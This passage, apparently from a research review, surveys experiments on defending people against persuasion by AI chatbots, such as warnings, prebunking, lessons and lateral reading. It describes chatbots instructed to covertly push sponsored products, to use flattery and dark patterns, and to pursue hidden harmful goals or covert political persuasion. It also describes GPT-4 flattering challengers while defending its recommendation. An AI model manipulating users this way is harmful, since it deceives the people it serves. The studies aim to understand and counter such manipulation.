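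Claim prebunks may work better against language models on subjects that people can predict, such as elections and vaccines, because they give the listener in advance the facts that a one-sided model would leave out. But unlike the articles in the election experiments, a live model can ask the listener what she has already heard and answer it, or move to an argument that the prebunk didn't cover.

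*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a different kind of inoculation, in which people learn about AI's weaknesses by experiencing its failures instead of only reading about them. The feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues give this approach some support, but the students learned to distrust a particular adviser rather than to recognize misleading arguments from any model.

Researchers have barely tested prebunking against live persuasion by AI. In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand wrote that little work had developed or tested any protection against conversational AI. The warning they tested was not a prebunk, because it gave people no example with a refutation. The election and health experiments show that models can deliver prebunks, but they used fixed texts as the attack, so they don't show whether prebunks work against live persuasion by a model.

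Researchers could test this directly by giving some participants a prebunk about the selective use of evidence, then having a model argue with all participants, for true claims in some conversations and false claims in others. The results would show whether the prebunk protects people mainly from the false claims, which no experiment has yet shown a warning can do.

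## Noticing manipulation and resisting it

The fourth premise of the argument that deliberation protects people is that they are persuaded less when they find a fault in a persuader's case. This assumes they notice that there is a case to examine. They plainly would with an argument about rent control, but they may not with a friendly hotel recommendation or a suggested ending for a sentence they are writing.

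### Shopping with a biased assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first, while others talked with one of five leading language models. In the simplest chat version, the model also put the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three versions, the model had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books.

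A person's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero. The table shows the average score for everyone in each group.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
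| Chat with a persuasive model | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive model, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive model, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. People chose sponsored books about as often in a chat as on a search page, but nearly three times as often when the model had instructions to persuade them.

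People had more trouble noticing that the model favoured certain books than identifying which ones. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked with the openly persuasive model thought it had favoured any, but 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

The models rarely made things up. They wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they added caveats to the rivals' descriptions. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the others, though the researchers didn't vary this at random. A shopper could read the description of her chosen book carefully and find nothing wrong, because the bias lay in how the model described the others. Similarly, someone could read the chatbot's answer in the bus lane example carefully and find nothing wrong, because the bias lay in the thirty streets it left out.

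The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be about 12 points, or there could be none. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the two groups took part a few weeks apart.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that notices work when they reveal a motive, since a "Sponsored" label reveals one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was talking. When people could later swap their book for $1, between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions,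 including the one with labels, so the sponsorship seems to have been new information even to people who had seen the labels throughout.

Another, more charitable explanation is that shoppers had little reason to resist. They had no earlier opinion to defend, and because the software picked the sponsored books at random, those books were on average as good as the others. A shopper who noticed that the chatbot was promoting a thriller, but still thought it sounded fun, lost little by choosing it.

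### Warnings in the middle of a conversation

A warning might work better if it appears when the model does something suspicious. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that reads a conversation as it happens and shows a cartoon dog, which barks when the program detects manipulation.

The 150 American participants planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation about social media, both with help from a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a dark pattern, a technique that steers people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The five kinds were flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up topics nobody had asked about, and giving harmful advice. After each one, participants had to make a choice. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although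 the first cost more and had worse ratings. Both hotels were real and had links to Google, so participants could check.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Everyone could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
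| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings during the conversation | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple warnings, which people could dismiss with a click, reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who received these warnings. The two briefings, a form of prebunking, reduced compliance by about 12 percentage points, but this fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). Compliance among people who were required to write a reply did not differ significantly from compliance without help or with the simple warnings.

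The experiment is too small to rank the defences. With 30 people per group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Simple warnings did 9 points better than warnings with a written reply, so they could really be nearly 20 points better or slightly worse.

Eighty percent of people flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and the simple warnings changed what people chose without making them flag more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Flags are a poor measure of recognition, though, because someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to report it as well. More surprisingly, people who had seen the dog bark repeatedly did not rate dark patterns as more common afterwards than people who had seen no warnings did.

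Following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake, either. People accepted 77 percent of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4 percent of those messages. But a flattering message can still contain a good suggestion, so someone who recognises the flattery might sensibly accept the suggestion. People followed the steering least often, 29 percent of the time, when the chatbot favoured one of two named options and they could compare the two.

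The compliance figures cover only choices where the chatbot was steering people, so they can't show whether warned people also rejected honest suggestions. They may well have, because the dog also barked at about four messages per person that weren't scripted to be manipulative.

### Making people stop and respond

The required reply was an example of cognitive forcing, which makes users respond or commit to a judgment before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

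Forcing people to deliberate has worked for single decisions made with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and some of the suggestions were wrong. In the three versions that forced deliberation, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

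Among the experiment's 199 participants, those in the forcing versions followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, but they still made some mistakes by following the AI that they would have avoided on their own. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped them most. People high in need for cognition benefited more, so this defence may do the least for people who don't like thinking hard.

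It might not carry over to a long conversation, for several reasons. A person who chooses an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion has a judgment of her own to compare it with, whereas the dog demanded a reply only after the chatbot had already steered the user. The dog also interrupted about a dozen times in 28 messages and accepted any text, so people could type a few words to get rid of it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing replies may have used up the attention people needed to scrutinize the message, or led them to rationalize what they already wanted to do, though the study measured neither effect.

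What people have to think about may matter more than how much effort it takes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether the AI's draft was ready. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

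Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but they were less effective, and asking both kinds may not have helped or may even have made things worse. Someone looking for a plan's assumptions has to consider what the text doesn't state, as does a listener who asks how many streets the chatbot chose from. The approach is therefore promising against selected evidence, although the AI in this experiment was not trying to persuade anyone.

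### Naming the tactic and the motive

The strongest result for the fourth premise comes from an interface that told people what was wrong with each message and why the chatbot might have written it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

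After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies. People could click on a reply to see the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic, how the tactic might be affecting them, and the hidden motive it might serve.

Without this help, people's belief in the claim the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. With it, belief rose by 3.3 points, a 78 percent smaller increase. People who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical. Their willingness to act on the advice fell, but by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions.

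People were swayed much less when they knew exactly what was wrong, but they knew because the interface told them. It took each tactic and motive from a plan that the chatbot wrote before replying and that an outside tool couldn't normally see. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. An ordinary user reading the same replies during a conversation is unlikely to do better than researchers working from a list of tactics.

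The program in the dog experiment matched the script about 80 percent of the time, but the script called for fairly blatant manipulation. A chatbot that argues from selected facts would give the program much less to detect.

Even with the tags, people did not resist in about 40 percent of their messages. They disputed the substance of the advice in 28 percent and confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5 percent. People who disputed the substance more often tended to move less towards the hidden goal, although those who were already unconvinced would also have had more to dispute.

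Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment measured how well people resisted manipulation, not whether they could tell a manipulative chatbot from an honest one. As with other warnings, some of the reduction may reflect a change in what people were willing to report.

### Suggestions that finish people's sentences

Influence is perhaps hardest to notice when it comes through help with your own writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant affected both the opinions they expressed in the post and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

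Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with a study of more than 2,500 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might continue that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitution. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. About three-quarters of recipients called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

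The researchers warned some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but "nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Why did these warnings fail when the ones Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion?

The reason may be that writing with an assistant gives people little to argue against. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI stop retrieving ideas from their own memory and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones it offers. They are still thinking, but about the AI's reasons, and whenever they develop one of them, they come up with another argument for the AI's side. In the conversations where warnings worked, people could respond to the model's case with objections, whereas the main way to respond to an unfinished sentence is to finish it.

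PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that live suggestions changed attitudes more than a fixed list of the same arguments did. If so, the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect.

Naaman now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This is much like the version of the meal experiment in which people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion.

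### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments make hidden influence look more dangerous than open argument, but a field experiment on political opinion found the opposite. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some people's views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

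Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, support differed by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and about 21 after the open conversation.

One reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. The subject came up this rarely even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service after five weeks to create more openings.

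Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also short, with sentences about basic income typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. That left little room for the facts and evidence that make models persuasive.

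People rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than a chatbot that had talked with them about autumn. For the covert chatbot, the corresponding increases over the unmodified one were only 0.13 and 0.12. So people recognized the open attempt to persuade them and changed their minds anyway, while the attempt they barely noticed had little effect. This shows that recognizing persuasion isn't enough to stop it, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise, because someone can see that a speaker is biased without finding any fault in the argument.

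The covert chatbot might have changed opinions more if people had come to it with the question it was biased about, as they did in the shopping and writing experiments. In the third week of the field experiment, the researchers tested this by paying people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some people and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.10 standard deviations of the shift remained three weeks later.

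Covert influence is therefore a greater danger where people regularly ask AI for advice. Elections don't seem to be such a case yet. The field experiment cites Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Shopping looks more worrying, since Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. In politics, this evidence suggests that covert influence is a smaller danger than open conversations people choose to have with a chatbot that argues well. Telling people that the chatbot is designed to persuade them will only partly protect them.

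A determined company could probably achieve more than the researchers, who told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or bias it on many subjects at once. Even a very small shift could matter in a close election. But a chatbot that raised politics more often or argued harder would be easier to notice, and even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it. People who notice a biased chatbot may protect themselves more by leaving it than by out-arguing it, although the participants, who were paid to stay, used it about as much as everyone else.

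## Training people to evaluate arguments and check sources

A listener who notices that a chatbot favours a conclusion still has to work out whether the conclusion is true. They can judge whether it follows from the evidence, consider how the chatbot came to produce that evidence, or check the evidence elsewhere. Researchers have tried to teach all three skills, but each protects people from different mistakes. Someone who reasons well can still believe an invented figure, and may not be able to identify it even if they know how chatbots work.

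### Lessons in judging claims

The best evidence that people can learn to judge claims, and keep the skill, comes from schools in East Africa. The Informed Health Choices project developed lessons on assessing claims about medical treatments. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, tested them on children aged 10 to 12 in Uganda. Sixty primary schools taught the lessons over one term, using a comic book that covered 12 ideas, including that one person's experience is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. Another 60 schools carried on as usual. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, pooled three trials of ten 40-minute lessons for older students, in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda.

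The researchers assigned schools to the two groups at random and gave students a multiple-choice test at the end of the term and again a year later. The table shows the percentage who passed.

| | Schools that taught the lessons | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69 | 27 |
| Primary, a year later | 80 | 51 |
| Secondary, end of term | 58 | 26 |
| Secondary, a year later | 53 | 29 |

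These are large gains from a single term of teaching, and they lasted much longer than the effects of most prebunking games. The one-year results are less certain because nearly half of primary school children and about a quarter of secondary school students missed the second test.

Some of the learning carried over to ordinary life. Chesire and colleagues asked ten students from each school to describe a health claim they had come across in the past week. Among students who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62 percent of those who had taken the lessons judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42 percent of those who had not.

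But the lessons did not clearly change the reasons students gave for acting on or ignoring a claim. More than 80 percent of students in each group cited personal experience, which the lessons had specifically warned against relying on. As with the prebunking videos, people got better at finding faults but did not use that skill much more when deciding what to do. About half of the teachers also noticed students believing some of the unreliable claims used as examples in the lessons.

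It is hard to say how much of the improvement was discernment. Six of the nine ideas in the secondary school lessons begin with "Do not assume", so a student who had simply become more doubtful might do well on many of the questions. But the lessons also taught students to look for fair comparisons, which helps them recognize good evidence as well as bad.

The primary school lessons covered the idea that people with conflicting interests may make misleading claims. This idea would help most against a chatbot instructed to persuade, but it produced the smallest gain of the 12 ideas taught. A year later, 47 percent of the children who had taken the lessons answered both questions about it correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who had not. For the idea about personal experience, the figures were 52 and 26 percent.

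### Sound reasoning from false premises

Suppose the chatbot in the bus lane example argues that sales fall on every street that gets a bus lane, that the High Street is about to get one, and that sales on the High Street will therefore fall. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so training in logic won't help a listener find a flaw. But the first premise is false, and the listener can only discover that by knowing or finding out what happened on other streets.

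Courses in critical thinking often teach people to spot fallacies, which are common errors in reasoning such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that this training helps people detect fake news. The training presumably works because fake news often contains fallacies, but a language model can mislead people without committing any.

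A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone may argue badly that smoking causes cancer, for example, so a person who rejects every claim that comes with a bad argument will sometimes reject a true one.

Lessons like those in East Africa go beyond logic and teach people what evidence a claim needs. A student who has learned to look for fair comparisons might ask how shops did on similar streets without bus lanes. If the chatbot has left this out, she has found a real gap in its argument. But she can't fill it herself, and a chatbot that is free to invent evidence can reply with a convincing but made-up comparison.

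### Learning the answer without learning the skill

Talking with a truthful AI might also teach people to judge claims, since they would see many examples of how to do it. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated fakes, first alone and then after discussing them with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, participants judged new items without help.

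People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while they had the model's help, and they changed their minds in 81 percent of the conversations where they had started out wrong. But they got no better at judging items on their own. Before they talked with the model in the last session, their accuracy was about 7 points lower than at the start of the first session, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items after the conversations, it was 15 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

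Rani and colleagues suggest that relying on AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. Their experiment gives better evidence that people learned nothing lasting than that they got worse. It had no group that judged the same news without AI, so people might have done worse because they were tired or bored by the third session. Accuracy had also partly recovered by the start of each new session, which fits tiredness or a brief habit of relying on the model better than a permanent loss of skill.

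The style of the conversation may matter. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own when the model had asked them guiding questions, and worse when it had given the answer at the start. These are only correlations, but a causal link is plausible. The East African lessons taught students a rule and then gave them exercises to practise it, while a model that gives the answer leaves people little to practise. A model instructed to change people's minds quickly will probably teach them poorly, even when everything it says is true.

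### Learning how a language model works

Another approach is to teach people about the language models that might persuade them. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first choose the most likely next word in a sentence, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of text. Then they imitate example answers to questions. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers and earn more points for picking the one that a reward system scores higher. The tutorial also covers why models make things up and how they pick up stereotypes.

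Half of the experiment's 274 participants used the tutorial, and the other half watched a video about the history of AI. The researchers then assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them for no good reason, and one helped them book a hotel but prioritized certain "Featured" hotels.

The tutorial reduced people's odds of going along with the chatbot by 42 percent. If 50 out of 100 people would have done so without the tutorial, about 37 would do so with it. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent. The money was imaginary, although the researchers asked people to treat it as real. They did not test whether the effect lasted beyond that session.

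Although the tutorial seems to have built general resistance, Fan and colleagues point to some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave the charity more on average ($72 against $63) and the scammer less ($43 against $61). They also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did. But the payment averages are weak evidence, because the payments were imaginary and the few people in each group who paid the scammer were self-selected.

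It isn't clear why the tutorial worked. People who did it rated their understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but those with higher ratings were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference either. Self-ratings may be too crude to capture what people learned. The tutorial may also have worked as a kind of prebunking, because it included examples of manipulation and had people choose persuasive messages about losing weight. If so, learning how models persuade may have mattered more than learning how they are trained.

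Knowing that a model learned to produce answers people like can keep a reader from taking fluent, confident prose as a sign of accuracy. But models write fluently whether or not they are right, so this knowledge doesn't help the reader tell which sentences to doubt. Unless she checks something, she can only lower her trust in all of them.

Knowledge of chatbots may help people catch their errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot suggested an answer to each and was wrong half the time. People who said they were more familiar with chatbots and AI were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. There was no clear sign that they were less likely to accept its answer when it was right.

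Discernment would produce that pattern, but distrust alone did not. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. But the researchers did not teach anyone about chatbots, so people who knew more about them may simply have been better at finding information.

### Reading what other sources say

Professional fact-checkers spend little time examining the page they are evaluating. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

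The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and respectable domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at a site and then opened new tabs to look up the organization behind it in other sources. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions, and they did so much faster.

Historians are trained to read documents critically, so a lack of deliberation is unlikely to explain their mistakes. Like the bus lane listener, they put their effort into examining a text whose author had chosen everything in it.

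Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2023) go further in *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, arguing that people need to choose what to ignore as well as what to think about, because attention is limited and much of what competes for it doesn't deserve it. One way to do this is lateral reading, which lets people decide whether a source is worth reading carefully before they do so. The others are removing distractions from their devices and refusing to respond to trolls.

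This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to weigh every argument on its merits. One drawback is that anyone who ignores unfamiliar sources will sometimes miss an outsider who is right. Kozyreva and colleagues can reply that quickly checking what other sources say is a better way to find such an outsider than closely reading everyone who claims to be one.

People can learn to read laterally, which means checking a source by looking at other websites. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) compared 499 American high school students, some of whom had taken six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading. Those students improved more at judging online sources than similar students in other classes, though the researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random. *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation about Science*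 (Panizza and colleagues, 2022) tested a pop-up that advised people to check other websites. The pop-up helped people tell scientifically valid posts from invalid ones when they didn't know the source, and paying them for accuracy helped more generally. Because these experiments included valid posts, they tested whether people judged posts more accurately and not just whether they became more suspicious.

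Lateral reading is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a website. One search may be enough to find out who runs a site and what they want, but knowing which company runs a chatbot doesn't help much in judging a particular answer. The listener has to check individual claims, and there may be a lot of them. In the contest with human persuaders, the models made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than an hour, compared with 14 minutes for the conversation. The listener could do better by searching for a good overview of the subject, or by checking only the one or two claims that would change her mind if they were false.

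### When searching makes things worse

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false or misleading news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, and compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online before deciding raised the share of wrong judgments about false or misleading articles by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30 percent.

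In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly called an article false switched to calling it true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. These three experiments had no group that reconsidered without searching, so some people may have changed their minds just because someone asked them twice. That can't explain the result of the first experiment, which compared separate groups.

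The effect was still about as large in the third experiment, which used the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear. The same was true in the fourth, which used articles about COVID-19, a subject that reliable outlets were covering heavily in June 2020.

In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's search results and found that the increase in belief was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics on which a search engine has little reliable material. Publishers of false stories often copy from one another and repeat distinctive phrases, so a reader who searches for one of those phrases finds a page of results that all seem to confirm the story. Reliable outlets may never have covered it, and most false stories are never fact-checked.

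Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but had no consistent effect on belief in true stories from mainstream ones. So searching made people more likely to believe stories from less reputable outlets, whether or not they were true. This is the opposite of the effect of games that make people suspicious of true and false news alike.

Searching may help where good refutations are easy to find. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* describes an experiment in which 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched for information. Their ratings of the videos' credibility were already low before the search and fell slightly after it. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't search, so its result is less reliable than that of the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues.

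None of this contradicts the trials of lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues gave people brief encouragement and instructions, not a course of lessons. Fact-checkers ask who is behind a claim and look through the search results before deciding which ones to open, which is different from typing a suspicious headline into a search engine. But advising people to "look it up" without teaching them how may do harm on the obscure topics where they most need help.

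### Getting people to check

People often don't check claims even when they can. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to the chatbot and recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

People were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. This counts against the third premise of the argument for protection, because people who could tell a suspicious answer from a sound one by reading it should have checked the wrong answers more often. But the questions were hard and the false answers were plausible, and people might have noticed cruder mistakes.

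Visiting ordinary websites did not predict whether people answered correctly. This was a hard test of web search, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Consulting another AI tool, such as a second chatbot, did predict more correct answers overall, but the link was clear only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI may have reassured people about correct answers without helping them much to spot false ones.

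More people might check an AI's answers if checking were easier. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question. The assistant gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click before continuing and others could skip. The rest had neither the icon nor the button.

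The icon alone did not reduce trust, according to the university's report by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked it. Those who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would make checking look more effective than it was.

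The assistant always gave false information, so the experiment can't show whether people who checked a true answer would have trusted it more. In principle they should, because a good check can confirm a claim as well as refute it. This is an important advantage over a warning icon, which looks the same beside true and false answers. But the button is only as reliable as the evidence it provides, and a company that wanted its chatbot to mislead people could supply a check that confirmed the chatbot's false claims.

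### Why questioning the persuader is not enough

It is natural to test a claim by questioning whoever made it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this with GPT-4. They were using it to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 of their prompts. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model.)

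When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it usually produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they still persisted, it combined appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave people large amounts of data they hadn't requested, which could lead them to override their own expert judgment. Since models persuade largely by supplying facts, asking a model to justify its answer may make it more persuasive.

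The study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, and notes that a student might also defend her work against a professor's criticism. Defending a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation is wrong. Questioning a model can also expose mistakes in its reasoning, as it sometimes did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it is much less useful for finding what the model has omitted.

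In the bus lane example, a listener has heard about eight studies that found a fall in sales. She knows that the chatbot picked them from 20, so she is 63 percent confident that bus lanes ruin shops. If she asks for more evidence and the chatbot describes a ninth study that found a fall, her confidence should rise only to 70 percent, because the chatbot could probably have found a ninth study even if the claim were only fairly likely to be true. If she asks about the studies that found no fall, the chatbot may say that they were small or badly designed. A persuader might say this whether or not it was true, so the answer should barely change her mind.

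Now suppose she finds a list of all 20 studies and picks five at random from the 12 that the chatbot didn't mention. Her confidence should drop to 33 percent if none of the five found a fall, and rise to 99 percent if all five did. Discernment requires that her confidence could change a lot in either direction depending on what the studies found, whereas the chatbot's answers were likely to change it in only one direction.

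Questioning works better on a persuader like Milgrom's salesman, who can't lie and whose silence suggests he is hiding something. A chatbot can change the subject or invent a study, and the listener might not notice.

An outside source helps only if its evidence was selected independently. Ten websites that copied the same false story are no better than one, and a second chatbot may have learned from the same text as the first or found the same misleading pages. Following the chatbot's own links can expose an invented study, but not real studies that the chatbot left out.
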